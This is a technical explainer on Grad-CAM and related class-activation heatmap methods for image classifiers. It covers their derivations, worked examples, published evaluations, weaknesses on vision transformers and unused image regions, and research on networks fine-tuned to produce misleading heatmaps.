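In a network that suits CAM, the gradient does not vary within a map. Differentiating the formula for y gives ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) = wₖ/Z at every position, and the average of Z equal numbers is the same number. Hence αₖ = wₖ/Z, and L(i, j) = ReLU(M(i, j))/Z. Scaling the heatmap for display removes the constant 1/Z, so Grad-CAM gives the CAM heatmap with its negative values set to zero. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling step as a sum instead of an average, in which case the constant is 1.)

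In a small example, a network has two 2 × 2 feature maps, followed by global average pooling and a linear layer. Map 1 responds to a cat at the top left of a photograph, and map 2 responds to a dog at the bottom right. For the class "cat", map 1 has a weight of 1 and map 2 has a weight of −1. The maps average 1 and 0.5, so the class score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
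|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activations in map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| CAM heatmap | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Gradient of the score with respect to map 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient of the score with respect to map 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Grad-CAM's weighted sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap, after the ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU discarded the −0.5 at the bottom right, which was the evidence against "cat". Before that step, the four values added up to the class score of 0.5. Afterwards they add up to 1, which would be the score if map 2 had no activation. The final heatmap shows that the top left supported "cat", but not that the bottom right halved the score.

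Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU to show only what supports the chosen class, since they expected negative values to belong to other objects in the picture. When they tested how well boxes drawn from the heatmaps matched the objects, removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Using the absolute values of the gradients gave an error of 58.19%, slightly below the original, but the heatmaps looked somewhat worse. The researchers note that most of the test images contain objects of only one class, so telling classes apart does little to lower the error.

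### Negated gradients and finer detail

To make a heatmap of the discarded evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient and leave the other steps unchanged. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in the marked regions should make the network more confident in the class. In the cat and dog example, the weights become −0.25 and 0.25, and the heatmap is 0.5 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere.

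This heatmap is always the part that the ReLU removed, with its sign reversed. Scaling can make it look stronger than it is, because the 0.5 in this heatmap and the 1 in the ordinary one would both appear in the brightest colour. The name "counterfactual" also overstates what the method does, because it doesn't remove anything from the image and run the network again.

Grad-CAM's coarse grid can show that a cat supported the class "tiger cat", but not which details of the cat did. For more detail, Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient with respect to the pixels but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. It produces sharp pictures of edges and textures, but these pictures are nearly the same for every class.

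Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation result. For "tiger cat", the product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog beside it. The heatmap removes the dog, but the stripes come from Guided Backpropagation, which produces almost the same picture for "boxer", the dog's class. The visible stripes are therefore poor evidence that stripes in particular raised the "tiger cat" score.

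Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to examine VGG-16's mistakes. In one example, the network classified a picture of a volcano as "sandbar". The map for "sandbar" marked the foreground, while the map for "volcano" marked the volcano, which helps explain the mistake.

Grad-CAM can produce a convincing heatmap even for a class to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a picture of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog, and the one for "tiger cat" still marked the cat, while the heatmap for "airliner" marked the background. The researchers present this as robustness to adversarial noise. It also means that a heatmap covering a dog does not show that the network recognised one, so a reader also needs the class probability.

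### The original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether the heatmaps could locate objects. In the ImageNet localisation challenge, an answer counts as correct only if both the class and the box around the object are right. VGG-16 had learned from class labels alone. For each predicted class, the researchers kept the parts of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

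The Grad-CAM paper compares Grad-CAM's boxes with boxes from pixel gradients, CAM, and c-MWP, an earlier method that traces a class back through the network using probabilities. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's numbers, gives the share of correctly classified images for which the box was also right.

| Method | Classification error | Localisation error | Correct boxes among correctly classified images |
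|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients, VGG-16 | 30.38% | 61.12% | 55.8% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 30.38% | 70.92% | 41.8% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 30.38% | 56.51% | 62.5% |
| CAM, altered VGG-16 | 33.40% | 57.20% | 64.3% |

Grad-CAM clearly did better than pixel gradients and c-MWP. Its lead over CAM was only 0.69 percentage points and came from the unaltered network's better classification. When both networks had the class right, CAM's boxes were correct slightly more often. CAM also had a lower error, 45.14% against 46.41%, when each method could offer boxes for its five most likely classes. These results support using Grad-CAM because it does not require altering or retraining the network, but they do not show that it locates objects better than CAM.

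Heatmaps also helped train other networks. Selvaraju and colleagues used them to give rough object locations to a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. When they replaced CAM with Grad-CAM, the overlap with the correct regions rose from 44.6 to 49.6 out of 100. The segmentation still missed the thin frames of bicycles because the heatmap's grid was coarse. In a picture of two people, it covered their faces but not their clothes, perhaps because faces were the strongest evidence for "person".

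Selvaraju and colleagues separately tested faithfulness, meaning whether a heatmap shows what the network used, because a heatmap can locate an object without doing so. For 2,510 photographs, they measured the rank correlation between each method's heatmaps and maps made by occlusion, which covers one patch at a time. The average was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation.

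From these figures they concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than the earlier methods. The ranking supports this, but all the correlations are weak. A rank correlation of 1 means that two maps put all the patches in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. Squaring Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.254 gives about 0.065, so the order in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. If the values follow a joint normal distribution, Grad-CAM and occlusion would agree on which of two random patches matters more about 59% of the time, compared with 56% for Guided Backpropagation and 50% by chance.

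Part of the disagreement may come from the occlusion maps, which depend on the size of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and preferred 35, which balanced sharpness and smoothness. Occlusion also misses evidence that appears twice in a picture, as with the two watermarks. A correlation as low as 0.254 therefore can't establish whether a heatmap is right or wrong.

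The localisation error of 56.51% and the correlations of 0.254 and 0.168 appear in both the paper that Selvaraju and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Computer Vision in 2017 and its longer revision of December 2019. A short version from 2016 gives 0.261 instead of 0.254 because it compares Guided Backpropagation with Guided Grad-CAM. The segmentation scores come from the 2019 revision.

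### Captions and answers about images

The score y in Grad-CAM's formula can be any number that a network computes from the feature maps through differentiable steps, not only a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues used this to study a captioning system in which VGG-16 processes the picture and a second network writes the text. They took the gradient of the caption's log probability with respect to the last convolutional layer. For a caption that mentioned a man and a pizza, the heatmap marked both but not a nearby woman, whom the caption did not mention.

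The Grad-CAM paper tested whether heatmaps for an image-captioning system highlight the region a caption describes. It took captions that a second system had written for particular boxes in a picture, and computed heatmaps for those captions in the first system. The Grad-CAM heatmaps were on average 3.27 times as strong inside the right box as outside it. The ratio was 2.32 for Guided Backpropagation and 6.38 for Guided Grad-CAM, and a uniform heatmap would score 1. The first system was trained on whole pictures and their captions, without boxes, so it had learned some connection between phrases and places from those alone.

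Results for single words were weaker. In the 2019 revision, Selvaraju and colleagues took the captions of 1,000 pictures and computed a heatmap for each word that named a visible object. The strongest point of the heatmap fell on the kind of object the word named only 30.0% of the time.

In visual question answering, a network receives a picture and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list, so Grad-CAM can treat an answer's score like a class score. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap marked the red lower part for the answer "red" and the yellow cap for "yellow". Grad-CAM's heatmaps for this task had a rank correlation of 0.60 with occlusion maps, against 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation. The 0.60 is much better evidence of faithfulness than the 0.254 for image classification. The correlation with maps of where people looked when answering the same questions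 was only 0.136, but a heatmap can be faithful without matching human attention.

A heatmap can also raise doubts about a plausible answer. A version of the network built on AlexNet answered "Tennis ball" when asked "What is the person hitting?" about a picture of someone playing tennis. Selvaraju and colleagues report that the heatmap did not mark the ball and conclude that the network answered from the context.

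### The doctors and the nurses

In the paper's best-known use of Grad-CAM, a heatmap led to a change in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell doctors from nurses. They used the top 250 pictures for each profession from a popular image search engine, split between training and validation. The network did well on the validation pictures, but its accuracy was 82% on a separate test set with men and women balanced across the two professions.

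Heatmaps for individual predictions often covered the person's face and hairstyle. The network also misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors. The researchers concluded that it had learned a gender stereotype. They then checked the pictures from the search engine and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

These percentages explain why validation had not revealed the problem. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses, or 85.5% of such pictures overall. On the balanced test set, the same rule would be right only half the time. The network reached 82% there, so it must have used other evidence as well.

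Selvaraju and colleagues then added pictures of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the number of pictures in each class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%. In their examples, the new heatmaps marked a white coat and stethoscope for a doctor and short sleeves for a nurse.

Grad-CAM only marked regions here. A heatmap on a face could come from a network that responds to gender, age, glasses or a surgical cap. The researchers used the highlighted faces and the pattern of mistakes to infer that the network responded to gender. They then guessed that the cause lay in the training pictures, counted the men and women in them, and decided what to add, all without Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM would have produced the same heatmaps if the network had learned the stereotype from entirely different pictures.

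Retraining gave Selvaraju and colleagues the strongest evidence for their diagnosis, because it tested the effect of changing the data. However, the new pictures may also have helped in other ways, for instance by adding more varied clothes and settings. They could have separated these effects by also training a model on equally varied new pictures that kept the old gender imbalance. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept. It also depended on their suspecting gender, which is easy to see and count in photographs. The procedure would be much harder to apply to a cause that nobody thought to look for.

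### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which do not have convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector, called a token. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, a process called self-attention. The standard design adds a class token, which does not represent any patch, and computes the class scores from that token alone.

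*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers adapt the method. They choose a layer, set the class token aside and arrange the patch tokens in a grid, in the order of the patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 gives a grid of 14 by 14 tokens. The first number in every token forms one feature map, the second number forms another, and so on. The calculation can then proceed as in a convolutional network.

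In a standard vision transformer, the patch tokens can no longer affect the class token after the last round of self-attention. The gradient of the class score with respect to the patch tokens is therefore zero from that point on, and a heatmap computed there is blank. For this reason, the documentation of MMPretrain, a software library for image models, warns against using the output of the last attention block. Its example for a standard vision transformer uses values from the start of that block instead.

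Avoiding a blank heatmap still leaves many options. Wall and colleagues list six places within each layer to take the values from. One can also either average the gradients over the patch tokens or use only the class token's gradient. For ViT-B/16, a common model with 12 layers, that makes 144 combinations, and one can then merge the results in different ways.

Wall and colleagues ran many of these combinations on one photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some heatmaps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost like the reverse of a heatmap on the dog. Middle layers often gave more plausible results than the final layer. A researcher who tries several options and publishes the most convincing heatmap would be selecting for plausibility. Readers could not tell from "we used Grad-CAM" which calculation produced it.

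Self-attention also weakens the link between a token and its patch, because each token takes in information from the whole image. A high value in the top left of the grid may therefore reflect something elsewhere in the image. Cheng (2025) shows examples in which Grad-CAM, applied to a vision transformer, fails to highlight the target regions, and proposes a replacement called GradToken.

In some models that combine text and images, text tokens draw information from image tokens through cross-attention. Grad-CAM can use the strength of the link between a word and each image patch as its feature map, which gives every word its own heatmap. In an example with BLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, Wall and colleagues found that the heatmap changed substantially with the choice of word and with the choice of layer.

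Grad-CAM remains widely used despite these difficulties. By April 2026, the 2017 conference paper by Selvaraju and colleagues had more than 20,000 citations. Researchers still compare new methods against Grad-CAM, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues did when they tested one on brain scans and everyday photographs. In December 2025, the library pytorch-grad-cam had 11,566 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

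In April 2026, Wall and colleagues searched three open-access collections of research papers and found 175 that had used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on vision transformers. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their adaptation or named earlier work that had made it. Another 17 cited only pytorch-grad-cam, which provides working code for vision transformers but no argument that the method suits them.

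## When Grad-CAM marks regions the network does not use

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of the gradient over all its positions. But a fully connected layer can multiply the same activation by different weights at different positions, for example by a large weight at the top of the image and by zero at the bottom. Averaging removes this difference, so the heatmap can mark places that had no effect on the class score.

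### A feature map with an unused row

In a small example, a network has one 2 × 2 feature map and a fully connected layer. For the chosen class, this layer weights both cells in the top row by 1 and both cells in the bottom row by 0. The top cells have values 4 and 1, so the class score is 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
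| Gradient of the class score with respect to the activation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| HiResCAM heatmap | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grad-CAM multiplies every activation by 0.5, the average of the four gradients. Its heatmap therefore marks the bottom right, which contributed nothing to the score, as strongly as the top left, which contributed 4 of the 5 points. If the bottom-right activation rose to 400, the score would still be 5, but the bottom right would dominate the heatmap.

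Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced this flaw to the averaging step and proposed leaving it out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds the maps together:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

A ReLU then removes the negative values, as in Grad-CAM. In the example, HiResCAM gives 4 and 1 in the top row and zeros below. These values equal the amounts each cell added to the score.

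### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that this match holds for every network in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a network has a separate weight wₖ(i, j) for each position in each feature map, and its class score is:

y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b

Here b is a constant. The gradient of y with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ(i, j), so H(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j). H(i, j) is the contribution of position (i, j) to the sum, and adding up H over all positions gives y − b. Grad-CAM replaces wₖ(i, j) with its average over the map, which the network does not use to compute the score.

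If the network has global average pooling before the fully connected layer, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is constant within each feature map, so HiResCAM, Grad-CAM and CAM give the same heatmap there. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this kind, so Grad-CAM does not have this flaw at the last convolutional layer of many common classifiers.

The guarantee does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as the VGG-16 that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, or heatmaps computed at earlier layers. In these cases, the gradient gives only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose two cells each have an activation of 4. A hidden unit outputs 5 minus their sum, or zero if the result is negative, and the class score is 5 minus the unit's output. The unit outputs 0, so the score is 5. A small change to either activation does not change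 the score, so both gradients are zero and HiResCAM marks neither cell. Yet setting both activations to zero would reduce the score to 0. HiResCAM may also not be the better choice outside the guarantee. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found that Grad-CAM outscored it on a vision transformer for breast MRI.

### How the two heatmaps differ on real images

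Draelos and Carin compared the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs with the objects outlined. To do this, they had to alter a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 so that they ended in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. They then measured the distance between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. The distance was zero for HiResCAM in all 20 classes. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet, it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

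The zeros follow from the proof rather than the experiment, because the HiResCAM heatmap itself records which locations the network used. The Grad-CAM figures show how much the two heatmaps differ, which is a fair measure of Grad-CAM's error in these networks.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps nevertheless matched the outlines of the objects slightly better, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet. When Draelos and Carin showed 250 pairs of heatmaps to paid online workers, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. The less faithful method thus tended to produce more plausible heatmaps. Draelos and Carin argue that one should never judge an explanation by its overlap with an object, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct heatmap would then mark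 the tracks.

Grad-CAM's error can also make a network look worse than it is. A network predicted lung abnormalities in two chest scans. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might have rejected the predictions because of a fault in the explanation.

### What a cell draws from the rest of the image

HiResCAM's guarantee applies to the cells of the last convolutional layer, but people interpret the heatmap laid over the image as describing individual pixels. Each cell depends on all the pixels in its receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it. In VGG-16, a cell that fills 16 by 16 pixels of the enlarged heatmap has a receptive field of 196 by 196 pixels, about 150 times the area.

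The pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually matter most. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence falls off from the centre along a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve and is strong in only a fraction of the field. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore enlarges the heatmap by spreading each cell's value over a Gaussian curve instead of interpolating between neighbouring cells.

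This correction assumes that a cell depends mainly on the pixels around its own position, which is not always true. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) altered an image step by step to push the activations in one cell towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed. In a ResNet101, some cells depended on a bear's head or ear, and others on large parts of its body and the background. In a fairly shallow face recognition network, cells depended mostly on the pixels at the matching position in the image. In two deeper face recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face.

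Zhang and Günther conclude that heatmaps enlarged from a feature map are unreliable in deep networks. They illustrate this with only a few images, so it is unclear how often the shift is large enough to mislead. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the worst case, in which the heatmap leaves out the pixel responsible for the prediction. In the invented cat photograph example, the network could carry information about the watermark to a cell that lies over the cat's face. HiResCAM would then correctly mark that cell, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the network had used the face.

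### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested Grad-CAM on networks that cannot use the lower part of an image, so any mark in that part must be wrong.

They first prove a theorem about a simple untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest activation in each small square, and one linear layer. The weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All other weights and the filters are random, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position (i, j) is at least:

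((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

Here h and w are the height and width of the feature maps, h′ and w′ are their height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the length of the vector of pixel values in the image patch that the filters cover at (i, j). The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it is the same in the half that the network does not use as in the half that it uses.

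The theorem covers only untrained networks, which have not learned anything that needs explaining. In such a network, Grad-CAM's weight for each map is as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value of the weighted sum is zero everywhere. It becomes positive only because the ReLU sets negative sums to zero. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM cannot separate used from unused positions when the weights are random. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some networks stay close to their starting weights during training, but they call the restriction to untrained networks the main limitation of their analysis.

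They therefore trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet. Its last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid of cells, and they fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lowest nine rows to the next layer. The remaining five rows have large receptive fields, so they still receive information from most of the image. Only the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network's first choice was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network with no weights fixed at zero.

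Each test image contained one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. Taimeskhanov and colleagues made 100 of these images by joining pieces of two photographs and another 100 with an image generator. For each heatmap, they calculated the square root of the sum of the squared values, first for the unseen part and then for the whole image. The table gives the first result as a percentage of the second, averaged over the images.

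| Method | Source of the weights | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | Class score when only the areas marked by the map remain visible | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the class score when the map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with strong activations counting more | 23.8% | 22.8% |
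| Grad-CAM++ | Average of the positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | Search for the weights that give the highest class score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, regardless of class | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, yet they also marked the unseen animal, so the problem comes from giving a whole feature map a single weight, however the method computes it. Only HiResCAM avoids this, and its zeros were guaranteed because the gradient is zero wherever the mask cuts the connection.

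The percentages can mislead because they are ratios of square roots. A uniform heatmap would score 49%, even though the unseen part makes up only 24% of it, and a heatmap that scores 22.7% has only about 5% of its total squared value in the unseen part. Eigen-CAM did worse than a uniform heatmap. The test images also make the error more likely, since each one has an animal in the unseen part for the filters to respond to. The experiment shows that the error persists after training, but not how common it is, because ordinary training rarely cuts off a whole region.

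HiResCAM made the opposite mistake in this network. Its enlarged heatmaps are always blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only the lowest 24% is unseen. The 37% in between can affect the class score through the receptive fields of the cells above it.

### Networks trained to give misleading heatmaps

A network can be trained to give misleading heatmaps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers to change their heatmaps while keeping their predictions nearly the same, with top-1 accuracy falling by about 2%. Some of the altered networks gave heatmaps that marked the border of every image, and others swapped the heatmaps for the "elephant" and "fire engine" classes. The changes held across the entire validation set, and fine-tuning against one heatmap method often changed the heatmaps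 from other methods too.

Heo and colleagues worry about a developer who finds that a model for predicting income relies on race or sex. The developer could alter the model's heatmaps instead of correcting it, then submit it to a regulator, who would not have the original model for comparison.

Such changes are possible partly because the probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. If a network adds 10 to every class score, the probabilities stay the same. If that 10 comes from the edges of the picture, the heatmap for every class will mark the edges, even though they do not favour any class over another. In a network with global average pooling, this heatmap would even be a correct account of the class score.

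Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, therefore replace the class score in Grad-CAM's formula with the difference between that score and the other classes' scores. Their preferred version subtracts the average of the other scores. When they fine-tuned four networks to give misleading heatmaps, this version's heatmaps changed much less than Grad-CAM's in three networks and slightly more in the fourth. HiResCAM offered no consistent protection. A heatmap that stays the same is not necessarily faithful, because fine-tuning may also change which parts of the image a network uses. On unaltered networks, the new heatmaps are almost identical to Grad-CAM's. The method also still averages the gradient over each map, so it keeps the flaw that HiResCAM corrects.

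*Finer-CAM* (2025) also subtracts the scores of other classes, but does so to show what distinguishes similar classes. For two similar bird species, it marked the difference in their wings.

*How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie* (2019) accepts that Grad-CAM is useful on ordinary networks, and deliberate manipulation does not show that it fails on them. But the paper points out that Grad-CAM relies on unknown assumptions about a network's parameters and design, so it is hard to rule out that ordinary training could violate those assumptions by accident. The masked VGG-16 supports this concern because its training did not target the heatmaps.

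### Keeping more of the gradient

SVD-Fusion CAM, by Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, lies between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. It arranges the gradients in a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each feature map. Grad-CAM replaces each value in this matrix with its column's average, while HiResCAM uses the matrix unchanged. SVD-Fusion CAM applies singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest one to three. It then multiplies the activations by this simplified gradient, position by position. In the 2 × 2 example, the gradient matrix has only one pattern, so SVD-Fusion CAM gives the same result as HiResCAM.

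The full method also combines heatmaps from two layers, one with a coarser grid than the other. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested it on brain scans with tumours and on photographs from PASCAL VOC. The table gives the median lift and how often the heatmap's strongest point fell inside the target. Lift is the share of the heatmap inside the target divided by the target's share of the image, so a uniform heatmap has a lift of 1.

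| Method | Lift, brain scans | Strongest point in tumour | Lift, photographs | Strongest point in object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 1.53 | 89.0% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 2.19 | 25.8% | 1.72 | 91.2% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 2.31 | 43.3% | 1.71 | 94.7% |

On brain scans, the heatmap's strongest point became more accurate mostly because of the second layer. The last layer has a grid of 8 by 8 cells, and the average pituitary tumour covers 0.9 of a cell. No choice of weights can show where in a cell a tumour lies. For these tumours, the strongest point was correct in 1.3% of heatmaps from Grad-CAM, 7.3% from the one-layer version and 27.7% from the two-layer version. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend adding a finer layer when the target covers fewer than about four cells.

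Using more layers can help even without changing how Grad-CAM weights them. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines Grad-CAM heatmaps from every convolutional layer and limits the effect of outliers. On a DenseNet121, this raised the heatmap's overlap with objects from 39.0% to 46.8%.

On photographs, SVD-Fusion CAM located objects better with only the gradient's strongest pattern than HiResCAM did with the whole gradient, although that pattern contains only 30 to 35% of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared values). Better localisation does not make SVD-Fusion CAM more faithful than HiResCAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that their weighting has the lowest bound on the error in predicting how small changes to the activations affect the class score, but only among weightings limited to the same number of patterns. HiResCAM has no such limit, and its error is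 zero.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also measured how the class score changed as they removed or restored pixels in the order given by each heatmap. On photographs, HiResCAM had the best average in both tests, though its lead over SVD-Fusion CAM when restoring pixels was not significant. On brain scans, HiResCAM was best when removing pixels and the two-layer version was best when restoring them, but the two-layer version's lead was also not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

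## How heatmaps are tested, and what the tests show

Researchers often use heatmaps as evidence of what a network relies on. For example, *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) presents Grad-CAM heatmaps as evidence that its crop-disease classifier uses the diseased parts of leaves and not the background. The strength of this evidence depends on how faithful the heatmaps are, which is hard to check because nobody has an independent record of what the network used. Most tests therefore change the parameters, the training labels or the image, and check whether the heatmap responds as a faithful one should.

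### Methods that score individual pixels

These tests usually compare Grad-CAM with methods that give every pixel its own score. The simplest method uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while computing this gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel with a value of zero always scores zero. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps for many copies of the image with random noise added.

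Integrated Gradients uses gradients from a series of images. The series starts at a baseline x̄, usually a black image, which represents missing input, and moves in a straight line to the actual image x. The score for pixel i is:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂y(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Here y is the class score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Software approximates the integral with a sum over many small steps. The pixel scores add up to the class score for the image minus the class score for the baseline, a property called completeness.

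Integrated Gradients can detect a contribution that a single gradient misses, as in the example where HiResCAM marked neither of two cells. If the cells are instead pixels, each with a value of 4, and the class score is again their sum, capped at 5, both gradients are zero at the image. On the path from a black baseline to the image, however, each gradient is 1 until the pixels sum to 5, which happens 62.5% of the way along. Each pixel therefore gets 4 × 0.625 = 2.5, and together they account for the rise in the class score from 0 to 5.

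### Randomising parameters and labels

An edge detector outlines sharp changes in an image without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that its output looks strikingly similar to some heatmaps. They devised two tests to find heatmap methods that, like an edge detector, don't depend on the network.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful heatmap should change. They used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or clothing. They compared the heatmaps from before and after with measures such as rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.

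In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the images. Such a network has to memorise the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same heatmaps for this network as for a normally trained one, it cannot explain what the normal network learned about how images relate to labels.

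The heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these methods pass. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Their heatmaps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers had random parameters. After training on shuffled labels, the Guided Backpropagation heatmaps did change, but they still marked most of each digit as positive evidence.

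The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depend on whether the comparison includes the sign of the scores. In a heatmap of a small bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the rank correlation between the original signed scores and the new ones fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The shape survives because both methods multiply by pixel values, and the product resembles the image even when random numbers replace the gradient. Someone viewing a heatmap of only the size of the scores would probably not notice that anything was wrong.

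Grad-CAM passed these tests, but less clearly than the overall verdict suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high, close to the values for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Passing is also a low standard, because a heatmap can depend on the parameters in the wrong way. For example, Grad-CAM marked animals in a part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked network could not use.

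### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) show that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. They first analyse a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer.

For each patch of the image, the plain gradient adds up the filters that responded to the patch, each multiplied by a weight from the fully connected layer. About half of these weights are negative, so the filters largely cancel out and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation prevents this by setting the negative weights to zero. The sum then resembles the patch, because a filter responds only if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the patch's vector.

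For example, a patch might have two pixels, with values (1, 0). A random filter responds to it if the filter's first number is positive. Among the filters that respond, the second number is negative as often as positive, so it averages to zero. The average of these filters is therefore a multiple of (1, 0), the patch itself. Averaging the responding filters for every patch rebuilds the image, whichever class the heatmap is for.

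The reconstruction needs enough filters for the averages to settle, and it needs fewer when the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. In a random network without convolutional layers, each hidden unit receives the whole image. Even with 70,000 hidden units, such a network gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

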